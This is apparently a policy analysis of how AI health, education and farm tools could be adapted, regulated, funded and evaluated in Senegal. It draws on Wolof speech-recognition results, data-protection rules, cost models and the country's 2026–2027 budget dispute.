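Google was testing its own product, and the Gates Foundation helped pay for the trial. But the team registered its plan in advance and published the unflattering results for grade 7 and for weaker pupils. The overall result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. Without adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, the gain is 0.22 and could be due to chance. The adjustment is standard practice and makes sense here because the Gemini classes started slightly behind.

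A ministry would struggle to copy the support these schools had. A monitor stayed at each of the 12 schools throughout the trial to charge the devices, fix technical problems and report cancelled lessons. This probably helps explain why 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the full 12 hours. Google notes that voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%.

### Other school trials

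The lessons in Sierra Leone had a fixed time and a teacher who set the task, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when pupils use a tutor on their own. Many other AI learning trials took place in settings very unlike a Senegalese classroom. In one trial included in the review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes.

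A second trial of Guided Learning, in Indian science classes, should help show whether the result holds elsewhere. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga registered it in August (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, 2026). All three also worked on the Sierra Leone trial for Fab AI, so the Indian trial will not be an independent check.

Senegal could run its own trial within a school year, and Jangalma, the learning platform with 200,000 users, would be a good tool to test. *Éducation et intelligence artificielle* (Ka, 2026) lists teacher training among the main elements of the country's approach to AI in schools, which fits the evidence for teacher-led use. To detect an effect as large as Sierra Leone's, a trial would need about 240 pupils in each group before allowing for clustering, and in practice about 48 classes, as in Sierra Leone. Half the schools should use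 the tool without a monitor, because most schools would have to use it that way.

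## Fitting tools to Senegal's languages, networks, laws and public systems

Suppose an AI assistant for pregnancy care has done well in ten health posts near Dakar. A nurse types a woman's symptoms in French, and a large language model in a foreign cloud replies with advice based on national guidelines. The developer now wants nurses all over Senegal to use it, and pregnant women to be able to phone it from home and describe a problem in their own language. A real tool would need much the same changes as this hypothetical one.

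### Who speaks Wolof and who reads French

French is the official language and, until recently, was almost the only language of Senegalese schools. Most people use Wolof in daily life, and more than 80% of the population speak it as a first or second language, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026). The other national languages are Pulaar, Serer, Diola, Mandinka and Soninké.

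Up to 3.7 million of Senegal's 18.5 million people may not speak Wolof, and they tend to be concentrated in certain regions. Pulaar speakers live mainly in Fouta Toro, in the north, and Diola speakers in Casamance, in the south. A phone line that operates only in Wolof could work well in Dakar but be useless to many women in either region.

Whether someone reads French depends largely on schooling, so the hub would need to check whether each tool's intended users can read it. Switching to written Wolof would be of limited help, because most people schooled in French never learned the official Wolof spelling, and some who went to Quranic schools read Wolof in Ajami, an Arabic-based script that few apps use.

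Speech avoids both problems. *Kallaama* (2024), a paper on recordings of Senegalese speech about farming, cites the success of WhatsApp voice messages as a sign that voice services in local languages could work.

Nurses were trained in French and can keep typing to the assistant in French, but women at home need a service that handles speech. The developer could introduce the nurses' version in new regions first and hold back the women's phone line until the speech software is good enough.

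### How to read a word error rate

Researchers usually judge speech recognition software by its word error rate, which compares the software's text with a careful human transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the human transcript

Suppose a mother says, "The baby has had a fever for three days", and the software writes, "The baby has a fever for ten days now." It has left out "had", replaced "three" with "ten" and added "now". That makes three errors in nine spoken words, an error rate of 33%, but only the "ten" would matter to a nurse. If the software had instead written, "The baby has had no fever for three days", the error rate would be 11%, but the meaning would be reversed.

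*CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a study of two Cameroonian language varieties, notes that the word error rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. The rate also counts a correctly recognised word as wrong if its spelling differs from the transcript. This inflates the figures for Wolof, which people spell in many ways. For example, one system wrote "Kilinig" for "Klinik", which most readers would understand.

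Commercial speech recognition systems typically have error rates of 5–15% in well-resourced languages, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026).

### How well software transcribes Senegalese speech

In *Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages*, Sy, Doucouré and colleagues (2025) continued training a speech model on 860 hours of Wolof from the web, then connected it to a Wolof language model. *WolBanking77* (2025) tested three models on banking requests. In *Enhancing Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Maternal and Reproductive Health*, Basilwango, Le Beux and colleagues (2026) adapted a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to the vocabulary our assistant would need. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers Fula, the wider language that includes Pulaar. The table also includes Scribe, a commercial product, and M-Kiriku,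 an open model from AI Hub Sénégal, both from the survey by Mbaye and colleagues.

| System | Speech it transcribed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sy and colleagues | Wolof from five collections | 35.7%, or 29.1% with the language model |
| *WolBanking77* | Wolof banking requests | 0.6–4.6% |
| Basilwango and colleagues | Wolof maternal health phrases | 23% on clean recordings, 31% on everyday ones |
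| Scribe | Wolof sentences from FLEURS, a standard test | 40.7% |
| M-Kiriku | Wolof, Pulaar and Serer | 8.6%, 24.5% and 19.8% |
| *WaxalNet* | Fula, not necessarily from Senegal | 36–39% |

The banking scores are very good because the task is narrow. The models were trained on about four hours of customer requests and tested on similar ones. A frightened woman calling on a poor phone line to describe bleeding is much harder to transcribe.

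M-Kiriku's 8.6% error rate would put Wolof within the commercial range. Mbaye and colleagues present it as a result on the FLEURS test, where the standard Whisper model's error rate was 97.4%. But FLEURS doesn't include Serer, so M-Kiriku's Serer figure must come from another test, and the Wolof figure may too. The hub could settle this cheaply by running all the candidate systems on the same few hours of Senegalese phone calls.

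#### A recogniser for maternal health

Basilwango and colleagues' work is closest to what our assistant needs. Twenty people recorded 750 Wolof phrases containing 250 maternal health terms, about two hours of speech. The team added copies with altered speed, pitch and background noise, which brought the total to about ten hours. Training on this material cut the word error rate from 46.5% to 23.2%, compared with 29% without the altered copies. This suggests that a small team can adapt speech software to a medical subject without a huge collection of recordings.

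The researchers then asked people across Senegal to record their own phrases in everyday settings. On these 1,340 recordings the rate rose to 31%, which is a better guide to how the software would perform in a real service. The team had split its original recordings by phrase rather than by speaker, so some of the voices in the clean test may also have been in the training data.

The error rate for the medical terms fell from 17% to 11%. But this rate counts errors letter by letter in the clean recordings, so it can't show how often the software would miss a danger sign in a real call. The developer would have to measure that directly.

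The phone line could reduce the risk by reading back to callers what it has recorded. If the software missed 10% of danger signs and callers corrected four out of five of these mistakes, it would still miss 2%. That is too high for a service that might tell a bleeding woman to stay at home, so unclear or worrying calls should go to a midwife.

#### Pulaar, Serer and the smaller languages

The *Kallaama* collection contains 55 hours of transcribed speech in Wolof, nearly 32 in Pulaar and 38 in Serer, according to OpenSLR, which hosts it. Experts have checked 35 of the 125 hours. The recordings are about agriculture, so they should be useful for farm tools, but a pregnancy assistant would still need recordings with pregnancy-related vocabulary.

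A much larger collection is less useful for Senegal than its size suggests, because it lacks Wolof. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the Gates Foundation and AIMS Senegal, describes 2,340 hours of transcribed speech in 19 African languages, including Fula. An earlier release included Wolof, but with transcripts that did not match the recordings. The Senegalese AI community GalsenAI repaired them, according to Mbaye and colleagues. It is unclear whether this mismatch is why Wolof is missing from the current list.

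Diola, Mandinka and Soninké are worse served, as the survey lists only recordings of single keywords for them. Developers could in principle adapt software for Bambara, which is related to Mandinka, but the best Bambara system still gets 47.5% of words wrong. For now, women who speak these languages would need a human interpreter or recorded messages.

Funding for language work is also available outside the hub. In August 2026, a programme backed by the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org chose 26 African-language projects from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper (2026). The maximum grant is $250,000, which is more than the Senegal hub would have each month if its budget were similar to that of Nigeria's hub.

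### Language models that write Wolof

After the software transcribes a question, a language model has to understand it and reply. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, adapted a family of open models to Wolof for the telecoms company Orange. They scored each model on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is the maximum.

Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 0.36 for understanding Wolof and 0.31 for writing it, up from 0.10 and 0.00 before adaptation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.45 and 0.35, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.41 and 0.27.

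Twelve Wolof speakers also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They somewhat preferred Gemini overall, but rated the Wolof of Orange's eight-billion-parameter model almost as highly as Gemini's. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the gap may have grown.

These results make an open Wolof model a serious option, but our developer would have three concerns. Orange built its models for customer service and tested their safety mainly in English. It offers them free only for non-commercial use, so a company selling the assistant to the health ministry would need another licence. Adaptation also halved the largest model's score for operating other software, from 0.70 to 0.35, largely because the model tried to use other software unnecessarily. The assistant would need this skill to look up guidelines and patient records.

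The developer could instead use a stronger model and translate questions and answers through French, much as the Kenyan farm service does through English. Google Translate seems good enough to try. Two native speakers rated its Wolof translations of 50 sentences an average of 4.59 out of 5 for preserving meaning. But even if all 50 had been perfect, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 6%, so someone would have to check many more medical sentences.

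A simpler assistant would match the caller's question to one of perhaps 200 fixed replies that midwives had written and a Wolof speaker had recorded. It could still play the wrong reply, but it couldn't make up a dose.

### ARED and the spread of written Wolof

Written tools will become more useful as more people learn to read their own language. ARED, the education organisation that took part in the Dakar Goalkeepers gathering, supports this through bilingual schooling. Its director, Mamadou Amadou Ly, won the 2025 Yidan Prize, an international education award (Diop, 2026, *Mamadou Amadou Ly premier Africain à remporter le Prix Yidan 2025*).

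Mbaye and colleagues report that Senegal's national bilingual model, which teaches in French and a local language, officially covers 7,325 of the country's 11,181 elementary schools. But the education ministry still has too few textbooks and trained teachers, and is exploring whether AI could help. According to Ka, the ministry also treats language inclusion and digital sovereignty as central to its approach to AI in education.

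Ly's priority is to move from experiments to proven solutions, according to the headline of an interview by Ndongo (2026), *Mamadou Amadou Ly*. This is very close to the hub's purpose, although ARED has no announced role in the hub. The hub could ask ARED's staff which words parents and children understand, which a word error rate doesn't measure. Children learning to read Wolof today won't be parents for years, so the phone line still needs speech.

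### The claim that accuracy rose from 8% to 71%

People often cite a figure from Rwanda to support the case for local languages. Amonimo (2025) wrote in *Rwanda Secures $17.5 Million AI Investment Deal from Gates Foundation* that projects at the centre hosting Rwanda's hub had used locally trained Kinyarwanda models to raise diagnostic accuracy from 8% to 71%. The article gives no source, and no published test with these numbers has turned up.

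The figure may come from a project that the foundation funded earlier, though this link is a guess. The Gates Foundation's *Unleashing the Benefits of Large Language Models (LLMs) to Low-Resource Languages* describes a plan by Alain Ndayishimiye, a researcher in Rwanda, to connect GPT-4 to a translation model called Mbaza so that community health workers could get advice on malnutrition. If this is the origin, the 8% probably describes GPT-4 working directly in Kinyarwanda and the 71% describes it with translation added. The percentages would then measure the quality of answers, not of diagnoses, and the improvement would come from translation rather than a locally trained language model.

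Better evidence points to a much smaller gap for newer models. In the Rwandan study of health workers' questions, Rutunda and colleagues found that answers were only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda and still better than those of local clinicians. A jump from 8% to 71% is believable when the original model barely works in the language, as was true of Orange's models in Wolof, but it shouldn't be used to predict how much adaptation would improve a current model. Before paying anyone to adapt a model, the hub can test several on the same few hundred Wolof questions.

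### Electricity, phones and connections

For an AI assistant at a health post, losing the signal for an afternoon is a bigger problem than the cost of data. A text-based assistant uses little data. Voice uses more, but a five-minute recording at a typical compressed rate of 2 kilobytes per second takes only 600 kilobytes. Thirty such recordings a day would use 18 megabytes, or about 450 megabytes in a month of 25 working days.

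The government is building better connections, but so far mostly not at health posts. *Senegal Launches Flagship Digital Projects Under its National Technology Program* (Fall, 2026) reports that the government has networked more than 50 state buildings, while Senegal has over 1,500 health posts. The government has also promised free high-speed connections by the end of 2026 in areas without internet access, where more than a million people live. It is unclear how many health posts this would reach, and little time was left by early December. The national strategy's target is at least 94% low-cost connectivity by 2034, according to Biometric Update.

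The assistant should therefore keep working when the connection fails. A phone can store a checklist of danger signs, such as heavy bleeding or convulsions, that works without AI. It can also save the nurse's notes and send them when the signal returns.

Electricity limits what else can run at the post. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, which a small solar panel can easily supply. A computer running a medium-sized language model might draw 200 watts. Over an eight-hour day, it would use 1,600 watt-hours, enough to charge more than 100 phones. The health ministry would have to check the hours of power and signal at each post before deciding which version to install.

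Rural people and women have particular difficulty getting access to digital services, according to *Goin' Digital*, a 2025 project sheet from the German development agency GIZ. Women at home may have no smartphone, but a voice call works on any phone. The call should be free so that women without credit can still get help. Some women will be using a husband's or neighbour's phone, so the service should not send text messages that reveal a pregnancy.

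### Where to run the model

Running the model on the nurse's phone would keep the data on the device and avoid the connection problem, but the model's size makes this difficult. At the precision Orange used, each parameter takes two bytes, so its eight-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. Compression can cut this to about 4 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, would fit on many phones, but it scored only 0.12 for understanding Wolof and 0.17 for writing it.

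A national data centre could run a larger model and keep the data under Senegalese law. Fall reported that the government already hosts public data at Diamniadio, near Dakar. The national strategy aims to host all sensitive data in Senegal by 2034. But running a language model takes different equipment from storing files, and it is unclear whether the state's centres have enough suitable processors. A health post also needs a working connection to reach Diamniadio, just as it does to reach a foreign cloud.

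A foreign cloud offers the strongest models and charges only for what the assistant uses, which suits a pilot. But it also makes the assistant dependent on a foreign supplier and sends data out of the country. Lecorvé and colleagues note that the law can restrict access to powerful cloud services in Senegal, which is one reason they built models small enough for a company to host itself.

The best arrangement for our assistant is probably to run the danger-sign checklist on the phone, and to run the speech software and an open language model in Senegal once the state or a local company has the processors. Until then, the developer could use a foreign model for the nurses' version and remove names, phone numbers and villages before sending anything. This would reduce the privacy risk but not eliminate it, because a rare complication and a date may be enough to identify someone in a small district.

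### Which permissions exist today

The Commission de Protection des Données Personnelles (CDP) applies Senegal's 2008 law on personal data, which treats health data as sensitive and limits transfers to countries that don't protect data adequately. Before expanding beyond the pilot sites, our developer should approach the CDP with a list of what data the assistant records, who can see it and where it goes.

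Permission for the pilot may not cover national use. A woman who agrees to let researchers study her answers for six months has not necessarily agreed to let a company keep recordings of her voice to train future software. The developer would need her separate consent for that, and she should still get advice if she refuses.

The rules for medical software are less clear. Senegal's pharmaceutical regulator, the ARP, also deals with medical devices, but it is uncertain whether it would treat an advice tool as one. The answer may depend on whether the tool only displays the national guidelines, much as a book would, or makes a medical judgement, such as telling a caller she doesn't need a clinic. The hub could save every developer time by getting a written answer from the regulator.

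Most of Senegal's AI-specific rules are still plans. OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026) describes a 2023 strategy that runs to 2028 and contains 52 actions. The strategy plans for a national ethics committee, a governance body, regulatory sandboxes and impact assessments. Regulatory sandboxes let companies test products under a regulator's supervision and special rules. In an impact assessment, the developer of a high-risk system works out who the system could harm before using it.

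| Rule or body | Status | What our developer can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law and the CDP | Exist | Apply before collecting health data |
| Medical device regulation | Exists, but its reach over AI advice is unclear | Ask the ARP for a written ruling |
| National AI strategy | Published in 2023, but not a law | Use it as a guide |
| Ethics committee and AI governance body | Planned | Use existing medical research ethics review |
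| Sandboxes and AI impact assessments | Planned | Agree a supervised test and write an assessment voluntarily |

The strategy was written under the previous government, and the OECD entry, updated in April 2026, records no evaluation of it. The strategy also criticises the country's older laws as too protective and not favourable enough to innovation. That criticism may be fair for a music app, but weakening protection for health data would be a poor way to help a tool that depends on women's trust. The hub could make an impact assessment a condition of its support without waiting for new laws.

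### Connecting to records and health statistics

The assistant is much more useful if it can read a woman's record. When she arrives, the nurse opens the record and the assistant reads her age, the stage of her pregnancy and earlier test results. The nurse then accepts or rejects its advice, and the record keeps both the advice and the decision. At the end of the month, the record system adds the visit to the totals for DHIS2, the software Senegal uses for national health statistics. The assistant should not send its own totals, because the ministry would count the visit twice.

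To exchange data, both systems have to use the same format and the same meanings. If one stores the length of a pregnancy in months and the other in weeks, a woman who is eight months pregnant could appear to be eight weeks pregnant. The developer would have to test such links with invented patient records before using real ones.

In health posts that still keep paper registers, the ministry should either introduce electronic records first or limit what nurses enter into the assistant to the few facts needed for one question, so that they don't have to enter everything twice.

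Fall reported in March 2026 that a new platform lets the ministries of finance, justice and health exchange data in real time. This is an advance for a state whose systems often could not exchange data. However, linking ministries in Dakar does not connect a health post in Casamance or give a private developer the right to use the platform. GIZ found that public institutions still lack some of the necessary skills. GIZ's project with the French agency Expertise France, which runs to 2027, includes work on digital services that can exchange data.

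### What a digital identity would add

The universal digital identity in the 2025 agreement with the Gates Foundation could help the assistant find the right record. Suppose 40 women in a district have the same name and are recorded as born on 1 January because nobody knew the exact day. If their birth years are spread evenly over 30 years, about 26 pairs of women will share both a name and a birth date. A nurse could easily open the wrong record and see someone else's blood group. A unique number would prevent most such mistakes and would also let a hospital find the notes from the health post.

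The assistant can be used before the national system is in place. A clinic can give each woman a card with its own number or a printed code, which would work well within a district. The national identity is most useful when she moves, goes to a hospital elsewhere or claims health insurance.

Making the identity compulsory poses the greatest risk of excluding people. Senegal has roughly half a million births a year, so if 5% of pregnant women lacked the identity, a strict rule would shut out about 25,000 of them. These women would probably be poorer and more rural than average, and in greater need of the service. Newborns also need care before anyone has registered them. Nurses should therefore be able to treat a patient and open a temporary record without an identity document, then join the records later.

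Surveillance is a risk even if everyone has an identity number, because using the same number across health, finance and justice makes it easy to combine files that used to be separate. For example, the assistant might record a suspected abortion, and Senegalese law prohibits almost all abortions. If women believe that the police could see what they tell a nurse, some will lie or stay away, and the assistant will give worse advice to those who still come.

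The official answer to these concerns is partly a promise of inclusion. The presidency has said the partnership should offer opportunities to every citizen, and the foundation's grant to Senegal Numérique is for "inclusive access". Biometric Update reports that the foundation also supports 50-in-5, a campaign to help about 50 countries build safe and inclusive digital systems by 2028. Patients can't enforce these aims. Hosting data in Senegal protects them better against foreign companies and governments, but it doesn't protect them against misuse by the Senegalese state.

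The data protection law gives the CDP a role here, and the system's design can add further protection. The health service could use its own patient number, with the link to the national identity held separately. Justice officials would then need a court order to connect the two. The record system could log every time someone opens a file and let the patient see the log. For our assistant, the simplest protection is to store less. A woman who phones to ask whether her headache is dangerous can get an answer without giving her name.

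## Paying for a tool after the grant and measuring whether it worked

Even if the pregnancy assistant passes its tests and helps nurses with every common complaint, it will need money each year for as long as anyone uses it. A grant usually pays for the first tablets and training, but tablets break and trained nurses move away.

### What a tool costs to keep running

The table shows what it might cost to use the assistant for a year in all of Senegal's health posts, based on the 2022 count of 1,584. The amounts are only illustrative.

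| Cost | Amount a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing tablets | $95,000 | One $180 tablet per post, lasting three years |
| Mobile data | $76,000 | $4 a month per post |
| Training | $95,000 | $60 per post for new staff and refreshers |
| Support | $120,000 | Eight people who answer calls and visit posts |
| Software, hosting and guideline updates | $174,000 | A small team of developers and clinicians, plus servers |
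| Safety checks | $40,000 | Doctors who review a sample of the advice |
| Total fixed cost | $600,000 | |
| Model use | $0.05 per consultation | Close to Penda's 4 cents per patient |

Most of this bill stays the same however often nurses use the tool, so the cost of each consultation depends mainly on use:

cost per consultation = $600,000 ÷ number of consultations + $0.05

The same national roll-out costs $12.05 per consultation at 50,000 consultations a year and $0.17 at 5 million. The lower volume works out to fewer than three consultations per post each month, and the higher to about 13 per post each working day.

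A pilot in 16 busy posts could also produce 50,000 consultations. It would need far fewer tablets, data plans and training days, so each consultation would cost about $6.80. That is still 40 times the cost in a well-used national service, so a pilot's cost per patient is a poor guide to the cost at scale.

### Who could pay

The health ministry is the natural payer for training and support, because it employs the nurses and has to keep the posts running anyway. At 5 million consultations, the full bill would be $850,000 a year.

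Health insurers could cover the five cents for model use as part of what they already pay for a consultation, so their payments would rise and fall with use. But they would have little reason to pay for tablets or software, and someone else would still have to pay for patients without insurance.

A telecom operator could provide the mobile data for free. Extra traffic costs an operator little, and the service might win it customers. In this example, though, data is only about an eighth of the fixed cost, and the operator could end the offer at any time.

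Patients can't judge whether the nurse's software is worth paying even 17 cents (about CFA96) for. On the women's phone line, even a small charge could stop someone from calling about bleeding. Farmers can better judge whether a service is worth paying for, but they can't pay much. In the groundnut example, the average household gained only CFA800 a season after the service's costs.

Another donor could take over when the first leaves, but the same problem would return in three years. Donor money is more useful for one-off purchases, such as the first tablets.

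Splitting the bill among several payers makes each share easier to fund but a shortfall more likely. If four payers each have a 90% chance of renewing in a given year, the chance that all four renew is only about 66%. One of them, preferably the ministry, should therefore agree in advance to cover any gap.

### A hotline that lasted and a service that closed

In 2012 Uganda's health ministry halted new digital health projects because donors and charities had started so many without coordinating them. Some services elsewhere in Africa outlasted their pilots.

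Malawi has one of the clearest examples. In 2011 the non-profit VillageReach started Chipatala Cha Pa Foni ("health centre by phone") in a single district, Balaka. It was a hotline where health workers answered questions, at first mainly about pregnancy and small children. The operator Airtel later carried the calls free of charge, and VillageReach spent years preparing the health ministry to take over the hotline, which it did around the end of the decade. The hotline survived because of public ownership and cheap calls, but the handover took much longer than the roughly three years a scaling hub's grant lasts.

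Babyl, in Rwanda, got further. The British company Babylon Health launched it in 2016 to offer consultations by phone. More than two million people registered, the government signed a ten-year agreement in 2020, and the country's community health insurance paid for members' consultations. By most definitions Babyl had scaled, but it still depended on its parent company and shut down when Babylon collapsed in 2023.

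The insurer's fees had apparently not made Babyl self-supporting, since a profitable service with that many users should have found a buyer. A government that relies on a private service needs to see its accounts and have the right to run the software if the company fails. Rwanda is now planning telemedicine again as one of its hub's five projects.

### Senegal's public finances in 2026

Senegal's government is short of money and in a dispute with parliament over its budget. An audit found large debts that earlier official figures had left out. Public debt was about 112% of GDP at the end of 2024, compared with the 73% reported for mid-2024, according to the Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF's Good Offices* (2026). The 2024 deficit was 11.7% of GDP instead of the planned 3.4%, though it fell to 5.4% in 2025.

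The discovery led the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to suspend its lending. On 1 September 2026 IMF staff agreed a new three-year programme of about $2.2 billion, but the fund's executive board still has to approve it (allAfrica, *Senegal and IMF Strike $2.2bn Deal*, 2026). Before that, the IMF wants Senegal to complete its budget framework, resolve the hidden-debt issues and secure financing from its partners (Ncube, *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan*, 2026). Senegal has also asked its foreign creditors to restructure what it owes them.

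Under the draft budget for 2027, most of the state's borrowing would go towards repaying old debt. In the opinion article *Sénégal 2027*, Sakho (2026) put the total the state would have to raise at CFA6,609 billion, including CFA4,552 billion to repay debt, more than 18 times the health ministry's proposed budget. Investment from the state's own resources would fall from CFA1,133 billion to CFA956 billion.

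Sakho also reported that the deficit would fall from 7.6% of GDP in 2026 to 4.7% in 2027. The real improvement is probably smaller, because Senegal recently revised its GDP upwards by about 20%. Judging by the amounts in francs, the 7.6% seems to use the old GDP and the 4.7% the new one. Measured against the new GDP, the 2026 deficit would be about 6.4%.

#### The fight over the budget

The National Assembly rejected an amended 2026 budget on 3 November by 109 votes to 20, and the revenue part of the 2027 budget on 18 November by 126 to 18. The majority party, Pastef, accused the government of presenting inconsistent figures, allAfrica reported. President Faye put the 2026 text into force by decree on 19 November. Ten days later he said the 2027 budget was "inevitably" heading for a decree too, but gave no date (Noude, *Loi de finances*, 2026). Faye relies on a rule that lets the president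 act if the Assembly has not reached a final decision within 60 days. In early December the Assembly's president, Ousmane Sonko, was still disputing that the first decree was constitutional (Xalima, *Budget adopté par décret*, 2026).

The budget deadlock affects the ministries that would have to adopt the hub's tools. The draft 2027 budget gave the health ministry CFA246.6 billion, 13.5% more than in 2026, but a parliamentary committee rejected it on 9 November over doubts about the figures, according to Xalima's *Santé : un budget de 246,6 milliards FCFA rejeté* (2026). Within days, deputies had rejected nine more ministries' budgets in committee, including those for agriculture and education, according to Xalima's *Sénégal : le budget 2027 s’enlise à l’Assemblée nationale* (2026). Ka's *Sénégal : Hôpitaux, médicaments, salaires… Ibrahima Sy tire la sonnette d’alarme* (2026) reports that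 the health minister, Ibrahima Sy, warned that the deadlock could delay health workers' salaries and cause shortages.

The finance ministry has also cancelled CFA295.6 billion of planned spending, including CFA58.5 billion for building 35 health centres and over CFA91 billion for two agricultural processing zones (Camara, *Centres de santé, Agropoles, Air Sénégal*).

### Getting a new line into the budget

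The state could afford the assistant even now. Its cost of $850,000 a year, or about CFA480 million, would be 0.2% of the proposed health budget and less than a third of the average cost of one of the cancelled health centres.

The difficulty is persuading officials to put an AI tool ahead of other spending. A minister who fears that nurses will go unpaid can't easily defend a new budget line for software, especially if no trial has shown that patients benefit. The tool would also compete with the ministry's plan to transform the health system from 2026 to 2034, which would cost CFA6,661 billion, according to Bassene's *Le ministre Ibrahima Sy engage 6 661 milliards FCFA*. That averages CFA740 billion a year, three times the ministry's proposed 2027 budget, although donors and other parts of the state would presumably pay for some of it.

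The digital ministry is looking for money too. On 3 December, at an event in Dakar to strengthen digital cooperation with the European Union, the Government of Senegal presented 16 digital projects that still needed more than CFA664 billion (about $1.2 billion). In September 2025 the authorities were seeking only CFA155 billion for their whole digital strategy. The two figures may not cover the same projects. If they do, either costs have grown or much of the money the authorities had "identified" has not become firm commitments.

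The government drafted its 2027 budget before the hub had named any tools, so the first realistic chances for a new budget line are an amended 2027 budget or the 2028 budget. The IMF programme is due to run until 2029, with the largest spending cuts in its first years. A three-year hub grant that began in spring 2027 would end in spring 2030, so the ministry would have to fund the tool from a budget that officials write in 2029. The IMF programme sets a minimum for social spending from 2027, but the only item the government names as social spending is cash transfers to poor households, so software for nurses may not count.

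The hub could find out early whether the ministry will ever pay by agreeing that the ministry covers 10% of the running cost in the first year, 40% in the second, 70% in the third and all of it from the fourth year. The first payment for the assistant would be $85,000. If the ministry can't find that much for a tool it says it wants, it is unlikely to find ten times as much three years later, and the hub should fund something else.

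### What to count

The number of clinics equipped, which project teams often announce, is the easiest figure to collect but one of the least useful, because an unused tablet counts as much as one that a nurse uses all day. The hub would need at least five measures.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sites equipped | Posts with a working device and a trained nurse | Includes posts that never use the tool |
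| Sites still active | Posts that used the tool for at least 10% of consultations in the past month, a year after training | A looser rule, such as one login a month, makes almost every post active |
| Consultations using the tool | Uses divided by all consultations in the post's register | Nurses may open the tool without reading the advice |
| Decisions changed | Cases in which the nurse's plan differs before and after the advice | A change can make care worse |
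| Outcomes | Recovery, complications or deaths, compared with posts that don't have the tool | Patients may get better or worse for other reasons |

The first four measures form a chain, and losses at each step multiply. If 60% of equipped sites are active, half of their consultations use the tool and 10% of those uses change the patient's care, then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03

so the tool changes care in 3% of all consultations at equipped sites. (This assumes that active and inactive sites are equally busy.) A press release could truthfully announce that every health post in the country had the assistant, while 97% of patients received the same care as before.

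The chain also changes the unit cost. If the equipped posts see 5 million patients a year, nurses use the tool for 1.5 million of them, and it changes care for 150,000, the $675,000 bill works out to $0.45 per use and $4.50 per changed decision. That could be very good value if many of the changes prevent serious illness, and poor value if most replace one harmless cold remedy with another. If one change in ten is for the worse, 15,000 patients a year receive worse care because of the tool, which is why the budget above includes safety checks.

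Equipping more posts would not raise the 3% figure. Raising the share of active sites from 60% to 90% would increase it to 4.5%, as would raising use at active sites from 50% to 75%. Both improvements depend mostly on coaching and repairs, which usually get little publicity.

The fourth measure takes some planning, because the nurse has to enter a provisional diagnosis and treatment before the software shows its advice, and the software then has to record the final decision. This takes extra time, so the hub could do it for a random one in 20 consultations. With 1.5 million uses a year, that would still give 75,000 comparisons.

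Rolling the tool out in random order, as suggested earlier, would provide a comparison group for measuring outcomes. The hub should choose its measures before the roll-out begins, so that whoever writes the final report can't pick only the ones that improved.

### What officials have promised

The hub seems to have no public target or deadline. At the launch, Gabi Adotevi predicted that effects would appear gradually over the coming years, but according to Ba, the prediction was about the foundation's support in general, which also covers digital identity and the delivery unit. A new identity card in 2028 would therefore fulfil the prediction, even if the hub had not brought any AI tools into clinics.

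A cautious statement was reasonable at that stage, because the hub had no announced tools and Rwanda's firmer promise of working applications by the end of 2026 already looked doubtful. But nobody could show that Adotevi's prediction had failed, because "gradually" has no end date and "effects" could mean almost anything.

The government does set countable targets for other digital work. The draft 2027 budget provides for putting 15 administrative procedures online and connecting 300 public bodies to the state's internal network (Diop, 2026, *La Poste : 3 milliards FCFA prévus*). These targets measure activity more than benefit, since a procedure can be online without anyone using it, but a deputy or a journalist can check them at the end of the year.

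The hub could publish a similar target within a few months of choosing its first tool. For example, it could aim to equip 200 health posts by the end of 2028, with at least 70% of them still using the tool a year later and the health ministry paying 40% of the running cost. It should also say in advance what result would make it stop. With a public target, the hub's managers would have to explain a failure, but the ministry would have a reason to believe them if they succeeded.

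### Does the foundation have too much say?

Nobody prominent seems to have publicly criticised the Dakar hub so far. The objections that apply to it come from older arguments about the Gates Foundation's role in health and farming.

Arata Kochi, who led the World Health Organization's malaria programme, made one of them in an internal memo that *The New York Times* reported in 2008. He complained that because many leading malaria scientists shared the foundation's funding, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and that independent reviews were becoming hard to get. Tadataka Yamada, who then ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that it did not hold the scientists it funded captive and that it encouraged outside review.

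The same worry applies to AI tools. The foundation backs the hub and has funded many of the tools the hub might choose and much of the evidence about them, including the randomised trial at Penda and the farm services in Kenya and Bihar. Researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to publish a bad result, and the hub may be reluctant to reject a tool its funder likes when its own grant is up for renewal.

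Some evidence contradicts the claim that the foundation gets only the results it wants. The Penda trial found no clear benefit to patients, and the researchers published that result. The foundation commissioned the research company Mathematica to evaluate AGRA, a programme for African smallholders which the foundation had helped to set up. In 2022 Mathematica reported that AGRA had missed its main goal of raising incomes and food security for nine million farming households.

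Even a funder that accepts bad results can have too much influence over which questions researchers ask. The $850,000 a year for the assistant could instead pay for about 130 nurses, if each cost $6,500. That would be one more nurse for every twelve health posts. A health ministry would naturally ask whether the software or the nurses would do more for patients, but a funder with a billion dollars set aside for AI has little reason to pay for the comparison. Capital FM reported a warning about basic services from the foundation's own Paulin Basinga, so he might well agree that someone should make the comparison.

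#### Dependence

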